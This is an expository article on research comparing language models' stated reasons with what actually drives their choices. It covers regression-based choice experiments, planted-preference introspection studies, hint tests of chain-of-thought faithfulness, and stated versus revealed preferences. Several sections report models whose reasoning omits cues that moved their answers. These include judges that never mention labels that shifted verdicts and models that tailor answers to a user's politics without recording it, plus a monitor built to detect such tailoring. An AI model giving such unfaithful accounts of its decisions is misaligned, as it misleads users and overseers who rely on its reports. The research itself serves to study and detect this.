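Each w is an attribute weight, and b captures any habit of picking whichever option has the label A. The software searches for the values that make the model's actual choices most probable. A weight of 1.2 means each step of advantage multiplies an option's odds of being picked by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If two applicants differ only by one step on that attribute, the model should pick the better one about 77% of the time.

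Here is one pair, with invented weights and b set to zero:

| Attribute | Weight | Applicant A | Applicant B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 1.2 | High | Medium | 1 | 1.2 |
| University | 0.9 | Low | High | −2 | −1.8 |
| References | 0.5 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Languages | 0.3 | High | Medium | 1 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to −0.3, so the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 43%, and the regression predicts B. The revealed driver is the attribute that contributed most towards B, here the university.

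Experience has the largest weight, but the applicants differ by only one step on experience and by two steps on the university, so the university contributes more to this decision. If the model said it cared most about experience, it would be describing its general pattern of choices correctly but not this choice. A fair test therefore has to compare the model's stated reasons with what each attribute contributed in each case, as well as with the overall weights.

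The formula also predicts the model's choice if the researcher changes the case. If both applicants had a medium university, the total would be 1.5 and the model should switch to A, choosing it 82% of the time. If they had equal experience instead, the total would be −1.5 and the model should stay with B.

### Stated reasons and revealed drivers

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used this method to check the reasons models give. They wrote choices on three themes, each with four attributes at three levels and a stated goal, such as the best five-year outcome for patients. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so no choice was obvious.

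Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, for eight settings in total. For each problem, the model chose an option and named the single most important attribute for that choice. For each theme and setting, they fitted a regression to the choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on 100 new ones. Each problem appeared in four versions, which changed the order of the attributes and swapped the A and B labels, and the model answered each version three times.

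| Theme | Attributes | Choices the regression predicted | Named attribute matched the revealed driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Efficacy, adherence, safety, durability | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | Effectiveness, compliance, safety, implementation ease | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | Capability, adoption ease, reliability, maintainability | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | | 80.4% | 61.0% |

A rule that gave every attribute the same weight predicted 69.2% of the choices, so the fitted weights captured something specific to each model. These weights may also have come close to the best possible accuracy. Two answers to the same problem, across versions and repeats, agreed only 73% of the time, so a rule that always picks the same option for the same problem could match at most about 84% of a model's choices.

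Two other versions of the drug theme replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named it as their reason in 0.2 to 0.3% of cases, and the regression identified it as the driver in 1.1 to 1.6%. The models were therefore responding to what the attributes meant rather than naming them at random.

The 61.0% figure understates how accurate the stated reasons are. Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option that the regression predicted, even when the model chose the other option. In those cases, a sensible reason would name an attribute that favoured the chosen option, and so could not match. If every match came from the 80.4% of choices that the regression predicted correctly, the named attribute was the revealed driver in about 76% of those choices (61.0 divided by 80.4).

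But a respondent could get most of the way to 76% with little insight, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If the three levels were equally likely, picking at random among those attributes would identify the driver about 60% of the time or more. The models' reasons did only modestly better than that.

Some of the remaining mismatches are hardly errors. Suppose B is one step better on both experience and the university. With the weights above, experience contributes 1.2 and the university 0.9, so experience is the revealed driver, but a model that named the university would be nearly right. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the model's actual choice. The stated reason and the revealed driver disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Close trade-offs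 can't explain the mismatches in the quarter with the largest gaps.

Each model also scored how decisive every attribute was, from 0 to 1, in a fresh session. The highest-scoring attribute matched the revealed driver 61.3% of the time, almost the same rate as the attribute the model named when asked directly. The scores were more consistent across repeats than the direct answers, so a model can be more consistent about its reasons without being more accurate.

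### Removing an attribute

When a stated reason and a revealed driver disagree, the regression could be the one at fault. Freedman and Toni tested this in three combinations of model and theme by changing the attributes and asking again. They either deleted an attribute from the prompt or set it to medium for both options. The second change is cleaner, because a model may guess at a value that is missing. Across the 314 cases in which the reason and the driver disagreed, the choices flipped as follows:

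| Change to the attribute | Choices that flipped when it was the revealed driver | Choices that flipped when it was the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The revealed driver had more influence on the choice than the attribute the model named. This result is the study's strongest evidence because it comes from prompts not used to fit the regression and doesn't depend on how Freedman and Toni counted matches.

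The percentages probably include some noise, because a model sometimes changes its answer when nothing relevant has changed. Pairs of answers to the same problem differed 27% of the time across all settings, so the 30.6% for stated reasons may be little more than this background rate. Repeating the unaltered prompts for the same 314 cases would show how much of each figure comes from deleting the attribute. The noise should affect both columns about equally, so the gap between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

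Freedman and Toni repeated the main experiment with a choice between hospital cybersecurity plans with six attributes. The regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, while the attribute the model named matched the driver identified by the regression in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases. They describe the regression as a reconstruction of the models' priorities, not the ground truth, which would require a planted preference that researchers had trained into the model and so already knew.

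### Immigration and hotel recommendations

Choice experiments with more realistic material have found larger and odder effects. *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) repeated an experiment in which the political scientists Hainmueller and Hopkins asked Americans to choose which of two immigrants to admit. The immigrants varied in nine attributes, including education, profession, language and country of origin. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each judged 10,000 random pairs.

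Employment plans mattered most overall for both models, as they did for the original respondents. A contract with an American employer had a weight of 4.39 for GPT-4, 2.37 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for people, compared with planning to look for work after arrival. Between two applicants who differed only in this way, GPT-4 would pick the one with the contract almost 99% of the time, GPT-3.5 91% and people 65%.

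Mao and Zhao also interviewed the models. GPT-3.5's stated position was that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but both models' choices favoured women. The weight for being male was −0.34 for GPT-3.5 and −0.52 for GPT-4, compared with −0.13 for people. If two applicants differed only in gender, GPT-4 would choose the woman 63% of the time.

The size of all the weights in a regression depends on how consistent the choices are, so a respondent who decides more erratically gets smaller weights for everything. GPT-4's larger weight on gender therefore does not show that gender mattered more in its choices than in people's. Ratios between weights avoid this problem. Gender weighed about 21% as much as a job contract in people's choices, 14% in GPT-3.5's and 12% in GPT-4's. Relative to the contract, gender mattered less in the models' choices than in people's, but it could still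 decide a close case.

The interview answer was also about what should matter, so the choices contradict GPT-3.5's stated principle but don't show that it misreported its own behaviour. For nationality, the interviews suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks, but in the choices GPT-4 gave Iraq and Sudan small positive weights compared with India, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. An audit based only on the interviews would have missed the preference for women and reported a bias against Iraqis that the choices didn't show.

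In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) compared twelve models' stated reasons for choosing hotels with their actual choices. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, which leaves less room to pick out flattering results. Each model chose one of five invented hotels in each of 3,024 sets, for users who were travelling on business, on a budget with young children, or as a couple who cared about sustainability.

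Their measure is simpler than a regression weight. It is the change in a model's chance of recommending a hotel when one attribute changes, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. With five hotels to choose from, the average chance of being recommended is 20%. Raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31.6 percentage points, and raising the price from $129 to $249 a night subtracted 30.0. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points, and having 2,100 reviews instead of 45 added 8.3.

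A hotel's position in the list carries no information about the hotel, yet on average across models, hotels listed first did 3.7 points better than those listed fifth. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a first-place advantage of about 26 points, while the other models mostly ignored position. Across the panel, being listed first was worth as much as a price cut of about $12 a night.

Each model also gave a short reason for every recommendation. Baig and colleagues ranked the attributes by how often the reasons mentioned them and by how much they affected the choices. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. The biggest gaps were for list position, which no model mentioned in more than 0.7% of its reasons, and chain membership, which one model mentioned in up to 55% of them although it hardly affected the choices. A model may mention a chain just to describe the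 hotel, so counting mentions is a rougher test than asking for the single most important attribute, as Freedman and Toni did. It is harder to explain why the models so rarely mentioned position.

Two of the three researchers work for a hospitality company, which has an interest in knowing what makes an assistant recommend a hotel. This affiliation doesn't matter much because the effects of price and rating were large, and all twelve models preferred cheaper and better-rated hotels.

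### Influences the list leaves out

A regression can assign weights only to what the researcher recorded. Baig and colleagues gave their hotels 40 names chosen to be neutral, such as "Hotel Arden", and planned a test to confirm that the names had no effect, but found that some did affect the recommendations. Because the names were assigned at random, they didn't distort the weights of the other attributes. But a name could have tipped an individual recommendation, and the regression would have attributed that choice to the rating or the price.

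Freedman and Toni's method carries the same risk. Their regression failed to predict about a fifth of the choices. Randomness can explain most of these errors, but an influence missing from the list would look just like randomness.

### Attributes that stand in for others

Randomly varying the attributes in a choice experiment separates the effects of what is stated, but the model may still infer unstated attributes. If GPT-4 treats an employer's contract as a sign that someone has vetted the applicant, the weight on contracts partly measures a preference for vetted applicants. Researchers could test this by stating separately whether each applicant has been vetted, which should lower the weight on contracts if GPT-4 is making that inference.

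The wording of an attribute can change its weight too. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms and divided each feature's weight by the weight on price to estimate how much a model would pay for that feature. The estimate for Llama 3.3 70B was HK$1,874 a night for access to the hotel's club. It fell to HK$864 when the researchers cut a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description. The shorter version may have sounded less attractive, or the longer one may have drawn more attention because of its length. The regression can't separate these explanations because it treats both versions as "club access".

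*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studies a related problem in people who rate AI responses. It tests whether a weak link between the priorities people state and the features they reward comes from poor self-knowledge or from measuring the features differently from how people perceive them. Stated reasons and fitted weights can disagree because the same name refers to different things in each. If a model uses "safety" to mean few side effects and the researcher's attribute covers any kind of harm, the model's stated reason could be accurate and still not match the fitted weight.

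### Interactions between attributes

The formula assumes that a change in one attribute has the same effect whatever the others are. Baig and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold. A high rating raised a hotel's chances of being chosen more when it was based on many reviews, which is sensible, since a 4.7 from 45 guests is less reliable than a 4.7 from 2,100. A regression without a term for the interaction between rating and number of reviews would give the rating one average weight, too high for hotels with few reviews and too low for hotels with many.

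Mao and Zhao left combinations of attributes out of their analysis, although their interviews suggested that some mattered. According to GPT-3.5's responses, for example, earlier tourist visits to the United States could cast doubt on a claim of persecution, because the applicant had not sought asylum then. The nine attributes, most with several levels, form 36 pairs, and Mao and Zhao warn that adding so many terms could make the analysis fit noise.

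Freedman and Toni checked for interactions with a table that gave each combination of differences its own estimate. It predicted 80.6% of the choices, compared with 80.4% for the simple formula. This is only weak evidence that interactions weren't important in their problems, because the test was unlikely to detect them. Four attributes with five possible differences each allow up to 625 combinations, but the researchers had only 400 training problems, so they had to pull the table's estimates towards those of an additive formula.

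### Weights that depend on the tested cases

An attribute's apparent importance depends on the range of values the researcher tests. If Baig and colleagues had varied prices only between $129 and $139, price would have changed few recommendations and ranked near the bottom. The averages also give every combination equal weight, although a 4.7-star hotel rarely costs $129 in real listings.

The fitted weights can change even when the cases stay the same. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four model settings short medical cases and had them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. From each model's choices and its estimates of how likely the illness was, they fitted the relative weight it seemed to give to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. When the prompt repeated the model's own probability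 estimate, which added no medical evidence, the model became more decisive and the fitted weight on avoiding deferral rose.

The fitted costs still described behaviour better than the costs the models reported. They implied the model's actual choice in 61 to 82% of cases, compared with 24 to 60% for the reported costs. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers estimated them from the same kind of choices the costs had to explain.

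Information about the user can also change the weights. In Reusens and colleagues' experiment, models told they were booking for a student on a budget almost always chose the cheaper room. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time, so price decided everything and the regression had nothing else to estimate. An assistant should respond to a user's budget, but these weights describe how it books for that student, not how it values hotel rooms in general. To learn whether what drives the decisions depends on who is asking, a researcher would have to include the asker as a variable in the regression.

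A choice experiment can also force an answer, as many political quizzes do. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) used models in place of human respondents and told them in the prompt that a valid answer always exists. Weights fitted to such answers may describe choices that a model makes only when instructed to choose.

### Predicting choices without copying the computation

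A regression can predict every choice a model makes and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model ranks four attributes, goes down the list until it finds one on which the options differ, and picks the option that is better on that attribute. If each attribute has three levels, scored 0, 1 and 2, an additive formula with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 would make exactly the same choices. The first attribute contributes at least 27 whenever the options differ on it, and the others can contribute at most 26 against it. The formula adds up all four attributes even though the model may have used only the first.

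Both accounts would also imply the same revealed driver in every case, so deleting attributes within the tested range wouldn't distinguish them. New cases with five attribute levels instead of three could show the difference. Two options could then differ by four steps on the second attribute, which would contribute 36 and outweigh a one-step lead on the first, so the formula would predict a different choice from the one the model makes.

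Real models decide less mechanically than this, and what drives their decisions is also uncertain. Freedman and Toni fitted three kinds of regression that predicted the models' choices almost equally well, but any two of them gave different drivers in 4 to 8% of cases. So at least some mismatches between a model's stated reasons and the drivers inferred from its choices depend on which regression the researcher picked.

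## Can a model report what drove its decision?

Freedman and Toni had to use a regression to infer what drove each choice, so they couldn't be certain that a mismatch was the model's mistake. Researchers can remove that doubt by using a *planted preference*, one they train into the model themselves.

### Planting weights and asking for them back

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make: Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each decision differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For every agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the agent always preferred the option with the higher score:

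score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, rescaled so that square metres and ceiling heights are comparable. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so no one could guess his weights from common sense.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in total. The training examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per agent, and the researchers used regression on those choices to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

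The researchers separately asked each model to put itself in an agent's place and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating a choice. They averaged ten reports per agent. Each request had a fresh context, so a model could not infer the weights from its choices.

| Whose reports | Weights the reports should match | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the training | Those the trained model had learned | 0.10 | −0.01 |
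| Model trained on choices only | Those it had learned | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, after training on accurate reports | Those it had learned | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model trained on choices only | Its own for 100 new agents | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Same model, after training on accurate reports | Its own for 100 new agents | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations. The top row shows that the models couldn't have guessed the planted weights from general knowledge. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights of half the agents, tested the models on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

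The last two rows concern weights that the researchers did not train into the models. The new agents never appeared in the training on choices, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about things like which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. The improvement suggests that the extra training helped the models report more than the installed preferences. But common sense could explain some of the accuracy. If a model chooses cheap cereal for Valjean because he is poor, anyone who knows the novel could guess the same weight. The extra training may have taught the models to turn such expectations into numbers, without giving them better access to their own decisions.

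### What a correlation of 0.54 leaves unexplained

At a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned ones (the square of the correlation). If both sets of weights followed bell curves centred on zero, the reported direction of a preference would match the learned one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other cases, a model would, for example, report wanting high ceilings while its choices favoured low ones, though most of these mismatches would involve attributes that mattered little. At a correlation of 0.75, the reported weights account for 56% of the variation, and the directions would match about 77% of the time.

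Part of the unexplained variation is measurement error, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. If a hypothetical 80% of the variation in the estimated weights were real, a true correlation of 0.60 would show up as 0.54. Some mistakes also don't lower the correlation, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation any study has found between the weights people report and the weights that guide their choices. The models came close to this after the extra training. But other studies, including Nisbett and Wilson's, found that people's reports were less accurate.

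### Acting on a preference long before reporting it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Models of every size learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about 0.9 between planted and learned weights. Only the largest learned to report its weights accurately, and it did so late in training:

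| Saved copy of Qwen3-32B | Learned weights against planted ones | Reported weights against learned ones |
|---|---|---|
| Early (checkpoint 1000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late (checkpoint 3000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The early copy acted on the preferences but could barely report them. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did even worse, and their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. In the newer Gemma 4 family, the small model didn't report accurately, but the 31-billion-parameter model did, and its reports didn't lag behind its choices. An auditor can therefore infer very little from a model's skill at a task about whether it can describe how it does the task. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the much larger commercial models would fail.

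A network processes text in successive layers, and Atkinson and colleagues think the delay depends on which layers store a preference. When they removed the trained changes layer by layer, the late copy of Qwen3-32B reacted five or six layers earlier than the early copy. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same choices but let only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers change. These versions reported their preferences much better than versions in which later layers could change too. One explanation is that the parts of a model that produce descriptions can use a preference only if it is stored in an early enough layer.

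A model's report can match its behaviour by coincidence or because the same stored preference produces both. To look for a shared cause, the researchers built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. But every accurate reporter was an extension of the late copy of Qwen3-32B, and every inaccurate one was an extension of the early copy. The difference in similarity may therefore reflect how long the underlying model had trained rather than how accurate its reports were.

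### Accurate reports without looking inward

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether their models introspect. They point out that training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it that Macbeth likes low ceilings, which it could later recall like any other fact, without introspecting.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and the model must represent something about its own processing rather than only react to it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passes a threshold could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting way. Singh and colleagues think Plunkett's design controls well for the first condition, but they consider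 it an open question whether the second is met.

They also tested an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude's internal state and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept only through the prompt, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a word. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected genuine injections, often classed these trials as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual, but not what it was. Similarly, a model might notice that a user has mentioned her politics without being able to tell whether this changed its answer.

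*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did this better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed and contrasts this result with a study by Siyuan Song and colleagues, in which models' judgements about grammar tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. A simple explanation for Binder's result is that a model can work out what it would answer and then describe that answer. Such a model could correctly predict that it would agree with a conservative user and still be unable to report why.

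Facts a model recalls about itself may be good enough for learning about a stable preference, but they are much less useful for finding out what happened in one conversation. Suppose a model usually puts a job candidate's experience first but gives more weight to the university when a particular manager is asking. If it describes itself from memory, it will name experience both times.

### Training models to explain themselves

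Researchers can also train a model on explanations they have checked. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used tools that analyse a network from outside to produce reference answers about Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned several models to give those answers. The questions covered what kinds of text activate an internal feature, what replacing part of the network's activations would do, and whether removing a piece of the prompt would change Llama's answer.

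When describing features, a trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference answers, up from 40 without training. Qwen3-8B scored 70 after the same training, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74. The advantage of self-explanation grew on a harder test that used complete activations instead of single features, where the copy scored 50, Qwen 21 and the larger Llama 34. However, Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the copy on both tests. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internals, which supports Singh and colleagues' view that such advantages follow from the network's architecture and need no special capacity for self-knowledge.

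The questions about removing part of the prompt come closest to asking a model why it decided as it did. If the removed part is the user's opinion, a correct answer states whether that opinion affected the decision. Li, Guo and colleagues found that models explained themselves better than they explained other models on these questions too. But to train a model this way, researchers must remove the text and record what happens, and they don't need the model's explanation for cases they can test like this. The method becomes useful if the model's explanations are also accurate in cases nobody has tested.

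Free-form descriptions have done worse. In *The Quine Test* (2026), ten models described themselves in 100 to 2,000 words, and other models read the descriptions before making 110 forced choices. On average, the descriptions did not enable the readers to match the writer's choices. The readers did better only when a text listed the choices or gave a rule for making them. When a model's preferences had been installed with an explicit written policy, its self-description conveyed them almost as well as the policy itself.

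The descriptions could be true despite this failure, since a statement like "I value honesty and care for others" could be accurate but too vague to settle 110 choices. Still, the failure calls for caution about experiments with planted preferences, because a preference that researchers can write down may be easier for a model to describe than one that emerged from ordinary training.

### Hint tests

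Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like a report of how the model made its decision, and researchers use hints to test whether it is accurate. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the hint probably influenced it, so they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

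Answers also change by chance, so the calculation has to account for switches the hint didn't cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 answers switch to B when the hint is present, and 10 would have switched if the question were simply repeated without it. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of the 40 cases, the apparent rate of acknowledgement is 30%. But the hint caused only about 30 of the switches, so if all 12 mentions came from those cases, the true rate is 40%. A study that skips the repeat therefore underestimates how often models acknowledge the hint's influence.

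Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that models gave plausible reasoning for answers that the bias in the prompt had determined. In 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length and found that these models also followed hints without acknowledging them.

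### Judges that don't mention what moved them

Developers often use one model to grade the output of another. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to pick the better of two texts and give a short reason. They added an invented label to each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" for one and "a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other, and then swapped the labels. The measured shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often a judge picked the first text. Each comparison used 100 pairs of either answers to factual questions or pieces of creative writing.

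| Judge and label | Kind of text | Shift towards the favoured label | Reasons that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recent or old | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, recent or old | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, recent or old | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, black or white author | Factual | −3 | 46% |

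In the last row, a negative shift means a lean towards the white author, and one this small could be chance. Qwen mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its reasons although the label hardly affected its verdicts, while Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates that shifted its verdicts by 71 points. A model's stated reasons can therefore leave out a cue that mattered or include one that had little effect.

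The percentages in the last column cover all verdicts, including those the label didn't affect. If swapping the labels changes the verdict in 30% of cases, a judge that always reported the label's influence might mention it in only about 30% of its reasons. A low rate therefore isn't always evidence of an omission, but a rate of zero alongside a 71-point shift is. The output format may have contributed to the omissions, since the instructions listed the verdict before the reason, and a judge that followed this order chose before it wrote its explanation. These are also older models, and newer ones that reason before they answer might do better.

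### Counting acknowledgements

Measurements of a model's candour depend heavily on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same reasoning with a Claude Sonnet model and with an automated pipeline that relied partly on text patterns. Sonnet judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, and the pipeline judged 82.6% faithful. They differed most, by 43 points, on sycophancy hints, so the scoring is least reliable for the cue that matters to audience-tracking. The study also found that the reasoning often acknowledged a hint that the final answer left out, so a user who sees only the answer would miss the acknowledgement.

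Getting a model to mention a cue more often doesn't necessarily make its reasoning more accurate. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, to encourage models to acknowledge cues. *Hidden cue use*, in which a cue affects the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, changed only slightly, falling for some combinations of model and cue and rising for others. The researchers warn that steering may simply make a model think about the planted cue, which could make a misleading hint more influential.

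### When the user's view is the unmentioned cue

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but a chat assistant can also pick up a user's views from her email or from notes it keeps about her. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models learned the user's preference (liberal or conservative, for example) from either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Some prompts summarized the preference plainly, while others gave raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

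Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They combined this with how often answers matched the preference:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

Unrecorded adoption is the share of answers that match a preference without the model recording a decision to follow it. If half the answers match and the model records the decision in 40% of those, unrecorded adoption is 30%. It was 3 to 21 percentage points higher in all 15 models when the preference came through a tool, and generally higher when the model had to infer the preference. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was about 25% when the model inferred the preference from a tool result.

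These figures probably overstate how often the user's view decided an answer. Each scenario appears once with each preference, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would match her about half the time. Across the 15 models, 43% to 58% of answers matched, depending on how the model received the preference. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But a model that took a position with the cue may still have reached the user's side for other reasons, and there would then have been no tailoring to record in its reasoning. The lower rate of recorded decisions for tool results could also mean that those cues had less influence.

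The researchers tried to make the reasoning more informative. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unrecorded adoption between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In several of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded adoption rose for messages. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. More reasoning reduced unrecorded adoption in the two GPT-OSS models but not in DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GPT-OSS models' answers matched the user about as often as before, but their reasoning recorded the decision more often.

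A second model can also look for tailoring. Given the context, reasoning and answer, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Including the reasoning raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user's message, and gave no clear gain when it came from a tool, so most of what the monitor could detect was visible in the context and answer alone.

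Reasoning that never mentions the user's politics is therefore weak evidence that those politics had no effect. An explicit mention is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the cue made a difference, as Qwen's remarks about ethnicity show. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's expected-answer probe could often identify the answer the asker wanted, but this doesn't help much either, because a model may use that information without reporting it.

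Plunkett and colleagues' results don't show whether a model can report how the person asking affected its answer, because they trained their models to weigh features of the options, not of the asker. Their models also had no obvious reason to distort a report about how much ceiling height mattered in a choice made for Macbeth. A user who asks "Did my being a conservative affect your answer?" probably hopes that it didn't, and a model trained to agree may tell her so. Since that report may also depend on who is asking, researchers can check it by repeating the original question with a different asker.

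## Do stated positions predict what a model does?

Economists distinguish a *stated preference*, which a person reports, from a *revealed preference*, which an observer infers from her choices. For example, she might say how much she would pay to live on a quieter street, and an observer could look at the extra rent she actually pays. The two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) gives the usual explanation that reports tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, while choices reflect context and trade-offs.

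The distinction between stated positions and behavior is less sharp for a model than for a person. In most studies, the model's "choices" are answers to written scenarios and have no consequences for it, so researchers are comparing two kinds of answer.

Suppose a model tells a user that employers should ignore where applicants studied, then picks the Oxford graduate from two otherwise equal applicants. The model may have given an egalitarian answer because it inferred that the user wanted one, which would be audience-tracking. The principle may also not settle this case, because an employer still has to break the tie somehow. Or the measurement may be unstable, and the model would have picked the other applicant if the prompt had listed them in reverse order.

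### General principles against particular cases

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas. They asked each one in ten paraphrases and took the share of answers favouring a principle as the model's stated preference. They then gave the model concrete scenarios with two options, changing one detail at a time, and took the share of choices that fitted the principle as its revealed preference. They compared the two preferences for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it did choose in the concrete scenarios.

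Suppose a model endorses a principle in 90% of its general answers but follows it in only 60% of the scenarios. The simplest measure of the gap is the difference, 0.30. Gu and colleagues also use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly the stated shares would mislead someone who used them to predict the choices:

divergence = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31 nats

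A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The result depends on the direction of the comparison. Starting from the choices and predicting the stated answers gives 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4), or about 0.23 nats.

The divergence also depends heavily on answers the model almost never gives. If the model had endorsed the principle 99% of the time instead of 90%, the difference would rise from 0.30 to 0.39, but the divergence would almost quadruple, to 1.17. At 100% it would be infinite. Ten paraphrases are too few to distinguish 99% from 100%, so the divergence can be very unreliable when it is largest.

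On average, the shares differed by 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini, and the divergence was 0.70 and 0.42, respectively. Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more than Gemini's. But both measures come from counts of the same outputs, so neither can show what happens inside a model. Some of the published figures also conflict. For one Gemini question about risk, the difference is 0.31 and the divergence is zero, but the divergence can be zero only if the two sets of shares are identical.

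The differences in shares are easier to trust, though chance inflates them because they can't be negative. A model that had a 70% chance of favouring a principle in every setting would still show an average difference of about 0.16 if each share came from ten independent answers.

Small changes to a scenario reversed some choices. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and it steered a car into one pedestrian to spare five, but it stayed on course when swerving would hit two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from its stated principle, but the general question never mentioned killing two people, so the three answers don't contradict each other.

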